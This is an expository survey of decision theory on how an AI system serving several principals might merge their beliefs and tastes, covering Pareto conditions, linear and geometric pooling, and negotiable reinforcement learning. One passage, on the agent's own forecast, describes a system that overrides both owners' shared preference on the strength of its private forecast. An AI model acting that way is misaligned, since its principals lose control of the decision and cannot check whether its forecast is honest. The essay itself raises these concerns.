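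Their main theorem applies the Pareto principle only to options based on sequences of such events. The merged utility function again has to be a weighted sum, but the merged belief is unconstrained. They consider this an advantage because deciding how much each person's interests should count is an ethical question, unlike estimating the chance of rain.

### Two other restrictions

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin tentatively suggested a different restriction, which requires the system to follow a shared preference only if the principals also agree about which events are more probable and which outcomes are better.

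This principle covers some cases that the restricted Pareto rule leaves out. If Tom's forecast of a dry week were 0.6 instead of 0.2, both owners would think a dry week more likely than a wet one, so both would prefer a great vintage in a dry week and ruin in a wet one to the reverse. Mongin's principle would require the system to share this preference, but the restricted rule wouldn't apply because the owners' forecasts would still differ.

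The restricted rule, in turn, covers cases that Mongin's principle leaves out. Suppose the owners have to name their wine. Each gives a utility of 100 to their own family's name, 0 to the other family's name and 50 to the name of the village. Both are indifferent between using the village's name and tossing a coin to choose between the family names. They rank the names differently, so Mongin's principle doesn't apply, but the restricted rule requires the system to be indifferent too.

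Mongin showed that his principle allows a merger without a dictator, but he rejected it because it requires the system to rank one event as more probable than another whenever all the principals do. This can be a mistake when the principals have different private information. He also noted that in Savage's framework this requirement is equivalent to *linear pooling*, or taking a weighted average of the principals' probabilities. His principle therefore leads to much the same formula for beliefs as the restricted Pareto rule.

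*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2021) proposes a *belief-proof* Pareto condition, which limits unanimity to beliefs that society could consider reasonable. It proves that this condition is equivalent to taking weighted averages of both beliefs and utilities, with nonnegative weights. The result holds in both Savage's framework and Anscombe and Aumann's, so it doesn't depend on having infinitely many states.

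A system that uses such averages respects every agreement that passes Gayer and colleagues' unanimity test, because those agreements also hold under any average of the principals' beliefs.

### What the theorem leaves open

Gilboa and colleagues require the belief weights to add up to 1 but don't otherwise restrict the weights, so some of the mergers they allow are absurd. For example, if Tom's utilities have a weight of 1 and Nadia's have a weight of −1, a great vintage and a ruined crop are both worth 0 to the system and an ordinary vintage is worth 30, so the system would sacrifice a great vintage to get an ordinary one.

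The formula allows any utility function for these three outcomes, since we can always find weights that produce it. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, observes that this normally happens when there are at least as many principals as outcomes. In such cases, the theorem does not restrict how we merge their tastes.

Negative weights can distort beliefs too. With a weight of 1.1 on Nadia's forecast and −0.1 on Tom's, the system would put the chance of a dry week at 97%, higher than either owner's figure.

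The formulas also allow dictatorship, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge, because one principal can have all the weight in both. Their result shows that a merged preference can take everyone into account, and they had hoped this would stop people from citing the impossibility theorem as a reason to ignore minorities. But a further condition is needed to ensure that the merged preference does take everyone into account.

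Finally, a principal's belief weight need not match her utility weight. With Nadia's forecast and Tom's tastes, the system would wait, by 90 to 70. With Tom's forecast and Nadia's tastes, it would pick, by 40 to 20. Separate weights would help if the owners hired a weather forecaster, whose opinion should affect the merged forecast even if her taste in wine doesn't count.

### Ruling out negative and zero weights

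Harsanyi had already shown that the utility weights can't be negative if the system must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every principal does. He also showed that all the weights can be positive if the system's ranking of lotteries satisfies strong Pareto as well.

The belief weights need a separate condition, since lotteries involve only probabilities that the principals agree on. Mongin, in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, used similar Pareto conditions for judgements of probability. Pivato and Tchouante expressed the idea using options with only two possible outcomes, where everyone ranks the two outcomes in the same order. If the system follows every shared preference between such options, the merged belief must be an average of the principals' beliefs with no negative weights.

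If a bet gives a great vintage when it wins and a ruined crop when it loses, both owners would rather it depend on a wheel that wins 95% of the time than on a dry week. The system must rank these options the same way, so it can't put the chance of a dry week at 97%. The same reasoning rules out every forecast above Nadia's 90% or below Tom's 20%.

These two-outcome options aren't lotteries, because the owners disagree about the chance of a dry week. They are safe instead because the owners want the same outcome. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* discusses a broader condition of this type, the *common-taste Pareto principle*, which respects unanimity when people have the same tastes over the outcomes at stake. Gilboa and colleagues point out that a separate condition for indifference is unnecessary because it follows from theirs. If two people with the same tastes are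 both indifferent between two options, they would still be indifferent under any weighted sum of their beliefs.

An AI system is unlikely to satisfy any of these conditions exactly, but small errors don't do much harm. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* contains an approximate version of the theorem, which we can illustrate with two tolerances:

- When every owner ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the system values it at most 2 points lower than the other.
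- When every owner thinks an event at least as likely as one whose probability everyone agrees on, including the system, the system's probability for the first event is at most 3 percentage points lower.

The system's utility for any outcome is then within 1 point of a weighted sum of the owners' utilities. Its probability for any event is within 3 percentage points of a weighted average of the owners' probabilities, where the weights are nonnegative and the same for every event.

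### Brandl's case for equal weights

Even if all the weights are positive, the system still needs to know what they are. Like Mongin's theorem, the one by Gilboa and colleagues concerns a single set of preferences, so the weights could change from case to case for no reason. Brandl looked for one rule that covers every possible combination of preferences, and he imposed six conditions:

- **Restricted monotonicity.** Suppose Tom doesn't care what happens, and the system is indifferent between two options. Tom then begins to care and prefers the first option. If his new belief gives both options the same odds as the system's belief did, the system must now prefer the first option too.
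- **Independence of redundant acts.** Suppose every option is exactly as good, in every principal's opinion, as some option on a shortlist. The system's ranking of the shortlist must then depend only on the principals' preferences over the shortlist.
- **Faithfulness.** If all the principals are indifferent between all options, the system is too.
- **No belief imposition.** The system can't end up with exactly one principal's belief unless it would have had that belief without her.
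- **Continuity.** Small changes in the principals' preferences cause only small changes in the merged preference.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which principal has which preferences.

The first condition, like the restricted Pareto rule, applies only when the relevant beliefs agree about the odds. Together with faithfulness, it implies the restricted rule. Faithfulness also prevents the system from adding an imaginary principal with a fixed belief and taste, which the other five conditions would allow.

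The second condition weakens Arrow's independence condition, which allows the ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose Nadia's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and *t*, and Tom's are 0, 1 and *t*. Under Arrow's condition, the system must rank the options the same way whether *t* is 0.01 or 0.99. Brandl's condition lets the system favour the third option when both owners like it almost as much as their favourite.

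Brandl proved that only one rule satisfies all six conditions, apart from cases where everyone's tastes are either the same or exactly opposed. This rule averages the principals' beliefs with equal weights. It rescales each principal's utilities so that their worst outcome is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, then adds them up, a way of merging tastes called *relative utilitarianism*. Both calculations leave out anyone who is indifferent between all options.

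The proof first uses restricted monotonicity, faithfulness, no belief imposition and continuity to show that each principal's weights are positive and depend only on her own preferences. Independence of redundant acts then makes the weights constant, and anonymity makes them equal. Without anonymity, each principal has a fixed belief weight and a fixed utility weight, and the two may differ.

The equal weights we have been using for Nadia and Tom follow Brandl's rule, because a great vintage is the best outcome for both of them and a ruined crop is the worst. But his proof requires at least three principals and four outcomes, and he leaves open whether the result holds for smaller cases like theirs.

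### The cost of rescaling

Rescaling prevents a principal from gaining influence by multiplying all their utilities by ten, but it makes the weights depend on which outcomes are on the list.

With the average forecast of 0.55 and equal weights, waiting and picking are tied at 55. Suppose the owners add a fourth outcome, in which the bank takes the vineyard. Nadia considers this just as bad as a ruined crop, so her utilities don't change. Tom considers it much worse and gives it −100 on his old scale. His utilities now cover a range of 200 points instead of 100, so rescaling halves every difference between his other outcomes.

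| | Great vintage | Ordinary vintage | Ruined crop | Bank takes the vineyard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, rescaled | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom, rescaled | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

An ordinary vintage is now halfway between a ruined crop and a great vintage, so it is worth 50 on the old scale instead of 55. Waiting is worth 55, so the system waits. Adding the bank taking the vineyard to the list of outcomes has settled the decision, even though neither waiting nor picking can lead to it. Tom has also lost influence because he has something terrible to fear.

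Brandl accepts that rescaling makes sense only if the list includes the best and worst possible outcomes for every principal. He quotes Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who proposed a similar rule for known probabilities in 1999 and wanted a list "limited only by feasibility and justice". A system that follows this advice should settle the list in advance and use it for every decision, because making a new list each time could change the principals' relative influence.

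Even with a complete list, the gap between best and worst may not matter equally to everyone. Suppose a third owner cares only about the colour of the label. Getting her favourite colour instead of her least favourite would count as much as Tom getting his best outcome instead of losing his vineyard. Her weather forecast would also make up a third of the merged forecast.

If that seems wrong, the owners can give up anonymity and choose unequal weights. They would then have to decide how much is at stake for each of them, which their choices between options can't reveal.

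## Forming the merged belief

Averaging can be the wrong way to combine the principals' forecasts, however carefully we weight each one, because two people may reach the same forecast from different evidence.

### Two draws from an urn

Mongin illustrated the problem with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Nadia and Tom each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing what the other drew. The system, which sees neither ball, asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two.

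If Nadia drew a white ball, the number is even only if Tom drew one too, so she says 10%. If she drew a black ball, she says 90%. Tom reasons the same way.

Now suppose both say 10%. Every weighted average of their answers is also 10%. But only someone who drew a white ball would say 10%, so both drew one, and the number is certainly even.

The main alternative to averaging, or linear pooling, is *geometric pooling*. With two principals and equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each possibility, take the square root, and rescale the results so they sum to one. If we do this with the reports about the even number, we get 10% again. The result is very different if Nadia and Tom report their beliefs about all four combinations of balls.

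| | Both white | Only Nadia's white | Only Tom's white | Both black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Linear pooling | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Geometric pooling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Geometric pooling gives zero probability to any combination that either Nadia or Tom has ruled out. Nadia has ruled out two of the four combinations and Tom has ruled out one of the other two, so only the true one is left.

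Mongin pointed out that the problem also disappears if the two hear each other's answers. Nadia would realise that Tom had a white ball, Tom would realise the same about her, and both would change their answer to 100%, so averaging would do no harm. More complicated cases may need more than one exchange, and Mongin conjectured that for any fixed number of exchanges, there is a case where the agreement still misleads. He connected this with Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be equal.

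An AI system that already passes messages between its principals can easily show them each other's forecasts and ask again before it pools anything.

### Complementary ignorance

*Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) calls it *complementary ignorance* when people agree only because each lacks information that the other has. In the paper's example, someone draws a card from a shuffled pack that includes one joker. Alice and Bob can bet either that the card belongs to a suit or that it is the joker, and they will split the winnings equally. Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red. That leaves each of them with 27 possible cards, including the joker, so each gives the joker a probability of about 4%. Both want to bet on a suit, but the card must be the joker because it is neither black nor red.

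The restricted Pareto rule doesn't help here. Alice and Bob agree on the odds, so both bets count as lotteries, and any weighted average of their beliefs also gives the joker 4%. Their tastes are identical, so no difference in tastes is cancelling out a difference in beliefs. Their agreement also passes the no-betting test, Qu's test and the unanimity test. The system can find the mistake only by checking how each of them arrived at 4%.

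Checking the odds against the system's own belief isn't enough either. Pivato and Tchouante describe a case in which two people and a planner each receive different private information. All three assign an event a probability of 3/4, although any two of them could rule it out by combining their information.

Mongin and Pivato considered two defenses of averaging. The first is that the system should average the beliefs Alice and Bob had at the start, then update on whatever their new beliefs reveal. This gives the right answer, but the averaging contributes nothing because the new beliefs alone reveal the joker. The second is that averaging was meant only for people without private information. Mongin and Pivato answered that it is partly a matter of convention whether a belief counts as a starting point or as the result of earlier evidence. For example, Nadia's forecast on Monday morning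 reflects everything she learned before Monday, and Tom may have learned none of it.

The evidence in these examples is conclusive once someone combines it, but people can make a similar mistake with weaker evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein observe in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people fail to recognise how strongly two weak signs of a rare event support it when combined.

Suppose a late frost has a 1% chance. Nadia and Tom each notice a different sign, and each sign is ten times as likely if a frost is coming. Either sign alone raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. If the signs are independent given whether a frost is coming, the two together raise the odds to 100:99, or slightly more than 50%. Linear and geometric pooling of the two forecasts both give about 9%. Geometric pooling would give the right figure if Nadia and Tom each reported a probability for every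 combination of frost and the two signs, but Nadia can hardly do that if she has never thought of Tom's sign.

The owners could instead tell the system how strongly their evidence favours each possibility. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* shows that nobody can summarise evidence about three possibilities as evidence about two without relying on someone's prior beliefs. Suppose Nadia has seen something that is six times as likely before a dry week as before a stormy one, and four times as likely before a drizzly week as before a stormy one. Someone who thinks drizzle and storms equally likely should take this as favouring dry weather over wet by 6 to 2.5, while someone who thinks nearly all wet weeks bring only drizzle should take it as favouring dry weather by about 6 to 4. So the system should ask for evidence in as much detail as it can use, and summarise it only after combining it all.

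### Pooling before or after the news

Linear pooling has another difficulty, even when everyone sees the same evidence. Suppose the owners again give forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 for a dry week. The barometer then rises, which both consider three times as likely before a dry week as before a wet one. Pooling the original forecasts and then updating the result gives a different probability from letting the owners update and then pooling their new forecasts.

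| Chance of a dry week | Nadia | Tom | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the barometer rises | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Pool first, then update | | | 0.786 | 0.818 |
| Update first, then pool | 0.964 | 0.429 | 0.696 | 0.818 |

The order of updating and pooling matters for linear pooling but not for geometric pooling. The barometer reading triples each owner's odds on a dry week. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of those odds, so the pooled odds triple too.

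With linear pooling, each owner's weight depends on whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating. Nadia expected a dry week, so she thought a rising barometer twice as likely as Tom did. After the barometer rises, updating their equally weighted pool gives the same figure as updating each forecast separately and then averaging them with a weight of two thirds on hers and one third on Tom's. Averaging the updated forecasts with equal weights ignores how well each owner anticipated the reading.

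A system that always averages its principals' latest forecasts can therefore lose money with no chance of a gain. Before the reading, its pooled belief implies a 78.6% chance of a dry week if the barometer rises. It should therefore be willing to pay about $79 for a ticket that pays $100 after a dry week, with a full refund if the barometer doesn't rise. Once the barometer has risen, its forecast is only 69.6%, so it will sell the ticket for about $70. It loses about $9 if the barometer rises and breaks even if it doesn't.

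The order can reverse a decision too. In Dietrich's new version of the duel, the first gentleman still gets 1 for winning and −5 for losing, while the second gets 1 for winning and doesn't mind losing. The first gentleman gives a probability of 0.85 to being stronger himself, 0.05 to the second being stronger, and 0.1 to the second having a better weapon and winning with it. The second puts the same three probabilities at 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. They then learn that the second gentleman doesn't have a better weapon.

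With equal weights on their utilities, refusing the duel is worth 0 to the pair. If we average their original beliefs and then update, fighting is worth 0.08, so they should fight. If we average their updated beliefs, fighting is worth −0.19, so they shouldn't. With geometric pooling, fighting is worth 0.01 whether we pool before or after updating.

### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich asked which ways of merging preferences let a group respond to evidence as a single Bayesian agent would. He worked in the framework of Anscombe and Aumann and imposed three conditions:

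- **Dynamic rationality.** If all the principals learn that an event has happened and update on it, the new merged preference is the old one updated on the same event.
- **Minimal Pareto.** If all the principals have exactly the same belief about every event, and all are indifferent between two options, the merged preference is indifferent too.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in the principals' preferences cause only small changes in the merged preference.

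Suppose there are at least three states, the principals' tastes are fixed, and there is always some state that every principal considers possible. Dietrich proved that a rule for merging preferences then meets all three conditions exactly when

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

p₀(s) = c × p₁(s)^w₁ × p₂(s)^w₂ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ.

The belief weights w₁ to wₙ are nonnegative and add up to one, and *c* rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The utilities are still combined with Harsanyi's formula, but the beliefs are now combined by geometric pooling.

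If everyone learns that one of two states will occur, such as dry weather or drizzle, their updated beliefs depend only on how likely they thought one was relative to the other. By dynamic rationality, the merged ratio of the two states' probabilities can therefore depend only on the principals' own ratios. These ratios must also be consistent across three states. If dry weather is twice as likely as drizzle and drizzle is three times as likely as a storm, dry weather must be six times as likely as a storm. The function that turns the principals' ratios into the merged ratio must preserve this multiplication, and the only continuous functions that do are products of powers of the principals' ratios. The exponents must add up to one, because if all the principals hold the same belief, the merged belief must equal it.

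The argument needs the third state. With only two, learning an event either rules out nothing or settles everything, so dynamic rationality demands very little, and Dietrich notes that linear pooling then meets his conditions as well. (The barometer still caused trouble with two states because a reading that merely makes dry weather likelier is not itself one of the states or a set of them.)

He also considered evidence that only one principal sees. If the merged preference must respond to that evidence as if everyone had seen it, the same formula follows, except that every principal's belief weight must be positive. This is why geometric pooling succeeded with the urn. If tastes can change too, the weights may depend on the principals' tastes but still not on their beliefs.

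### What geometric pooling costs

The first drawback is that the merged belief depends on how finely we divide the states. If the owners split a wet week into drizzle and a storm, the merged probability of a dry week can change even though none of them has changed their forecast for a dry week.

| | Dry | Drizzle | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Tom | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
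| Geometric pooling | 0.714 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

The pooled chance of a dry week rises from 60% to 71%, although neither owner has learned anything about it. It rises because Nadia and Tom disagree about which kind of wet weather is likelier, and geometric pooling gives less weight to an event when they disagree about its parts. Linear pooling would give 55% whether or not wet weather is split into kinds.

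Dietrich replied that people's probabilities often shift when they consider finer possibilities, so linear pooling isn't fully stable in practice either. An ideal agent would avoid the problem by describing the states as finely as possible from the start. But a real system can only describe them in limited detail, and with geometric pooling the level of detail it chooses can affect what it does.

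Geometric pooling can also change a probability that everyone agrees on. If Nadia gives a dry week, drizzle and a storm probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Tom gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the pooled chance of a dry week is 56%. Both owners would rather bet on a wheel that wins 53% of the time than on a dry week, but the system would choose the dry week. Minimal Pareto allows this because the owners' beliefs aren't identical, while restricted Pareto would require the system to keep the agreed 50%. Dietrich conjectured that no reasonable merging rule can satisfy both restricted Pareto and his own conditions unless it adopts one principal's belief as the merged belief.

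If one principal gives a state zero probability, the merged belief does too, whatever the others think. This is useful when she has evidence that rules the state out, but dangerous when she is merely stubborn.

The condition of dynamic rationality itself is open to dispute. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, considers two experts on a disease. Alice gives a 90% chance to no outbreak and a 10% chance to a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. An outbreak then occurs, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. If we look only at their updated beliefs and trust them equally, each kind of outbreak has a 50% chance. But Alice thought any outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less. If we average the original beliefs and then update, a mild outbreak has only a 9% chance. (Geometric pooling gives no answer at all, since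 Alice and Bob never considered any of the same possibilities.)

In another of Yang's examples, two doctors put the chance that a patient is healthy at 90% and 80% after a test. Before the test, both considered each result equally likely. After the other result, the first doctor would have put the chance at 50% and the second at 0%, so the actual result raised both doctors' estimates. Someone who hears only the final figures can't tell this, because one of the doctors could have ignored the test and still given the same figure.

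Yang also proved an impossibility result for a decision maker who has her own tastes and consults experts for their beliefs. Suppose she follows every preference that all the experts' beliefs support, and likes an option at least as much as before whenever all the experts become more optimistic about it. If she must also get the same result whether she pools the experts' beliefs before or after updating, she has to follow a single expert every time. Geometric pooling avoids this only because it sometimes overrides the experts' agreement, as with the bet on the wheel.

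Yang proposes a weaker requirement, that the order make no difference when the experts gave the evidence the same probability beforehand. Together with the other conditions, it leads back to linear pooling. It also fits the barometer example, where the order mattered because Nadia thought the reading twice as likely as Tom did.

Linear pooling therefore makes most sense when the principals have rival accounts of how the world works and later evidence may show whose is better. The system should then pool the original beliefs once and update the result, rather than average new forecasts every week. Geometric pooling works better when the principals have seen different things and can describe their beliefs in detail. If they each report a single number based on separate evidence, neither formula is reliable.

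### Settling the tastes and leaving the belief open

One way to avoid choosing a formula for beliefs is to specify only the merged tastes. Pivato and Tchouante do this using the later decimal places of an uncertain number, because people with very different beliefs about the number nearly agree on the probabilities of those digits.

Suppose Nadia and Tom disagree about what share of the region's grapes, from 0 to 1, will survive the season. Nadia thinks higher shares are more likely, and her probability density rises steadily from zero at 0 to its maximum at 1. Tom's density is the mirror image of hers. Their forecasts for the share's successive digits still converge quickly.

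| Chance that the digit is a 7 | First decimal place | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 15% | 10.5% | 10.05% |
| Tom | 5% | 9.5% | 9.95% |

You can learn a lot from the first digit about whether the share is high or low, but almost nothing from the third, because the numbers with a given third digit, such as 7, are spread evenly over the whole range. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why we can rely on the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how hard someone will spin it. Mark Machina later named it *almost-objective uncertainty*.

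We can use the digits to imitate any lottery. To imitate a 60% chance of a great vintage, we give the owners one if the *n*th digit is from 0 to 5, and a ruined crop otherwise. As *n* grows, everyone's probability of a great vintage approaches 60%, whatever their beliefs, so the option's expected utility approaches that of a lottery with those odds.

Pivato and Tchouante apply a weak Pareto principle to sequences of such options. If every principal clearly prefers one sequence to another from some digit onwards, the system must not have the opposite preference. This still rules out negative weights in the merged utility function, provided there is at least one pair of lotteries that all the principals rank the same way.

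Private information can't easily create a false agreement here. If Nadia learns that more than half the grapes will survive, her forecast for the first digit changes a lot, but her forecasts for the distant digits hardly change. She and Tom agree about those digits because of how the events are constructed, not because each is missing information.

Pivato and Tchouante's second principle, which covers options with only two possible outcomes, requires averaging beliefs but doesn't restrict the merged tastes. A system can therefore adopt either principle without the other, and the urn example gives it a reason to. If Nadia and Tom both win a prize for a correct bet on whether the number of white balls is even, they both prefer to bet that it is odd, and the second principle requires the system to follow that preference. A system whose principals have different evidence should therefore accept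 the first principle and reject the second.

Other approaches also leave the merged belief open. Mongin and Pivato assume two sources of uncertainty and apply the Pareto principle only to uncertainty from one of them. In their solution, everyone has the same probabilities about that source, the merged utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities with positive weights, and the merged belief about the other source has no connection with the principals' beliefs. Pivato's *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* applies the principle only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn more, which again leads to a weighted sum of utilities.

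Asking about options that depend on the distant decimal places of a crop report settles the merged tastes, because the answers show how the system trades off one owner's interests against another's. That is the only purpose of these options, which play no part in running the vineyard. Options that depend on a roulette wheel whose odds everyone accepts would show the same thing more simply.

These results don't supply a merged belief. Mongin and Pivato acknowledged that leaving the belief open doesn't fully solve complementary ignorance, and claimed only that "at least it does not give an incorrect answer".

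### The agent's own forecast

The system still needs a probability for a dry week, and it could use its own best forecast. What Mongin calls the *ex post* school in welfare economics, which includes Peter Hammond, takes this position. The school rejects the Pareto principle for uncertain options when people's beliefs differ, but keeps it for outcomes. The merged utility function then depends on the principals' utilities, and the system uses its own belief to calculate expected utility.

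This avoids most of the problems above. The merged preference satisfies expected utility theory, and no principal has to be a dictator over tastes. The agent has one belief and updates it in the ordinary way, so the order of pooling and updating no longer matters. It doesn't have to accept agreements that rest on conflicting forecasts or missing information.

Mongin complained that the school says too little about where the agent's belief should come from. At best, its members advise the agent to take all relevant information into account. He also corrected the misunderstanding that an agent with its own forecast can ignore its principals' beliefs, since those beliefs are evidence. In the urn example, an agent that listens to both reports knows for certain that the number is even, while one that ignores them can only calculate that two black balls are the most likely result.

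To use forecasts as evidence, the agent has to know how reliable they are. Suppose it starts by thinking dry and wet weeks equally likely. Its records show that Nadia's forecasts of 90% have been twice as common before dry weeks as before wet ones, and that Tom's forecasts of 20% have been three times as common before wet weeks as before dry ones. If their errors are independent, the odds on a dry week are 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. The average of the two forecasts is 55%. If Nadia and Tom get much of their information from the same website, their errors are not independent, and the calculation has to allow for that. A formula that uses only the numbers 0.9 and 0.2 can't take either the reliability of the forecasts or their shared information into account.

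The approach looks most attractive when the agent knows more than the people it works for, as an AI system with satellite data and years of weather records might. Suppose Nadia now puts the chance of a dry week at 30% and Tom at 20%, so both want to pick now. The system puts it at 90%. With equal weights, it values waiting at 90 and picking at 55, so it waits. This overrides both owners' preferences but is consistent with their tastes, since Nadia would wait at any chance above 40% and Tom at any chance above 70%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more" rests on a similar idea.

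But this gives the system a great deal of power. Unless one option is at least as good as the other in every state by the merged utilities, some forecasts favour one option and some favour the other, so whoever chooses the forecast can choose the decision. Nadia and Tom may have no way to tell whether the system's 90% forecast is honest or one it chose to justify waiting. They would have more reason to trust the system if it recorded its forecasts before it knew which option each would favour, and if they could compare its past forecasts with what happened.

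The system should also show them its evidence, if it can. If this raises both of their forecasts above 70%, they will want to wait too. If their forecasts stay at 30% and 20%, a system following the ex post approach will still leave the grapes on the vine, and Nadia and Tom will bear the loss if it rains.

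## Using each principal's own beliefs

The agent can judge each option for Nadia by her forecast and for Tom by his, then add up the results. It then needs no merged belief and never overrules a preference that both owners share. If both want to pick the grapes now, it picks them, even if its own forecast favours waiting.

Mongin showed in 1998 that a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with positive weights, satisfies every form of the Pareto principle. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found that if an AI system keeps observing new things while it acts, such a sum requires its priorities to shift towards whichever principal predicts those observations better. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, presented a revised version of the result, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto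 Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried it out in a small simulation.

### A bet about a cake

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. The robot sees the colour before it divides the cake.

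A *policy* specifies what the robot does after anything it might observe. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs.

| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always share the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Alice gets it all if it is red, Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 |
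| Alice gets it all if it is red, and they share it if it is green | 29 | 18 |
| They share it if it is red, and Bob gets it all if it is green | 18 | 29 |
| Alice always gets it all | 30 | 0 |
| Bob always gets it all | 0 | 30 |

Always sharing the cake is the only policy in the table that isn't Pareto-optimal. Alice and Bob would both rather give it all to whoever is right about its colour, because each expects to win.

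Their agreement is spurious because no shared forecast would make both of them prefer the bet to sharing. Alice prefers it only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3, so the bet fails the no-betting test. If both used the average of their forecasts, 50%, the bet would be worth only 15 to each of them. An agent that keeps the full Pareto principle still has to accept the bet.

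### How the weights move

Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some weights w₁ and w₂ that aren't negative and add up to 1, it maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].

Here E₁[U₁] is Alice's expected utility under her own beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is Bob's under his. The sum covers the whole policy, which the principals evaluate before the agent has observed anything.

The theorem also says what the agent must do at each step. Let *o* be everything it has observed so far. It must choose the action *a* that maximises

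w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o, a].

P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under Alice's prior beliefs, given the agent's earlier actions. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the utility Alice would expect from the action after updating on the observations, if the agent followed its policy from then on. Since an action's value depends on what the agent will do later, the calculation works backwards from the last step.

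The agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability they gave to what it has seen. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Using these as the weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the same calculation favours Bob.

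A robot that updated its principals' expected utilities but kept their weights fixed couldn't settle the bet. It would give Bob every cake if Alice's weight were below 1/3, share every cake if it were between 1/3 and 2/3, and give Alice every cake if it were above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it would be indifferent between the options on either side, but one principal could still expect no more than 20.

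Different beliefs don't always lead to a bet. If Alice and Bob started with equal weights, and Alice put the chance of red at 60% and Bob at 40%, a red cake would shift the ratio of their weights only to 3:2, and the robot would still share the cake. If they had the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) would always be equal, so the weights would never change and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

The theorem doesn't specify the starting weights. The robot settles the bet if Alice's starting weight is anywhere from equal to Bob's to 4.5 times as large. From there up to 18 times as large, it gives her the whole cake if it's red and splits it between them if it's green. Above that, she gets the whole cake either way. Critch points out that a policy that serves only one principal is Pareto-optimal, though nobody would expect two nations to agree on it. Each side will compare the policy with the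 best it could do without an agreement. If Alice and Bob could each get half a cake without the robot, the bet would be the only Pareto-optimal policy in the table that both would accept.

### The proof

Suppose the agent can choose at random between any two policies before it starts. Each principal's expected utility is then a weighted average of their expected utilities from the two policies. So if we plot every policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, the points form a shape with no dents. At any Pareto-optimal point, we can draw a straight line that touches the edge of the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives weights for the two expected utilities, and the policy at that point maximises their weighted sum.

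If a weight is zero, the converse holds only in the weaker sense of Pareto optimality that Desai and colleagues use, which requires that no other policy be better for everyone. With all the weight on Alice, for example, a policy can maximize the sum even if it harms Bob in some way that makes no difference to her.

The next step combines the two principals' decision problems into one, which begins with a coin flip that the agent never sees. The coin lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts; if it lands tails, the same is true for Bob. The agent's expected utility is then w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], so a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is the best policy for a single decision maker facing the combined problem.

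Such a decision maker should update its belief about the coin by Bayes' rule, so the odds on heads after it has observed *o* are w₁P₁(o) to w₂P₂(o). By a standard principle due to Richard Bellman, it can then choose the best action for the situation it has reached, without considering situations that didn't arise. Together, these give the rule for each step.

The coin is imaginary, and Critch admits that reasoning as if it were real confuses "is" with "ought", because it means taking evidence that Alice is right about the world as evidence that her goals are the right ones. He suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

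The proof also shows that the agent's choices are consistent over time. A system that averages its principals' latest forecasts with fixed weights can lose money for no possible gain, as we saw with the barometer. This agent avoids that because it behaves like a single Bayesian who began with one belief about the coin. If its principals had identical tastes, it would act as if it had averaged their original beliefs once and then updated the result.

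When the principals have different tastes, evidence about the world also changes what the agent values. Nadia thought a rising barometer twice as likely as Tom did. If the barometer rises, their equal weights become two thirds for her and one third for him. Picking now then drops in value for the system from 55 to 50, although it still guarantees an ordinary vintage and neither owner values that vintage any differently.

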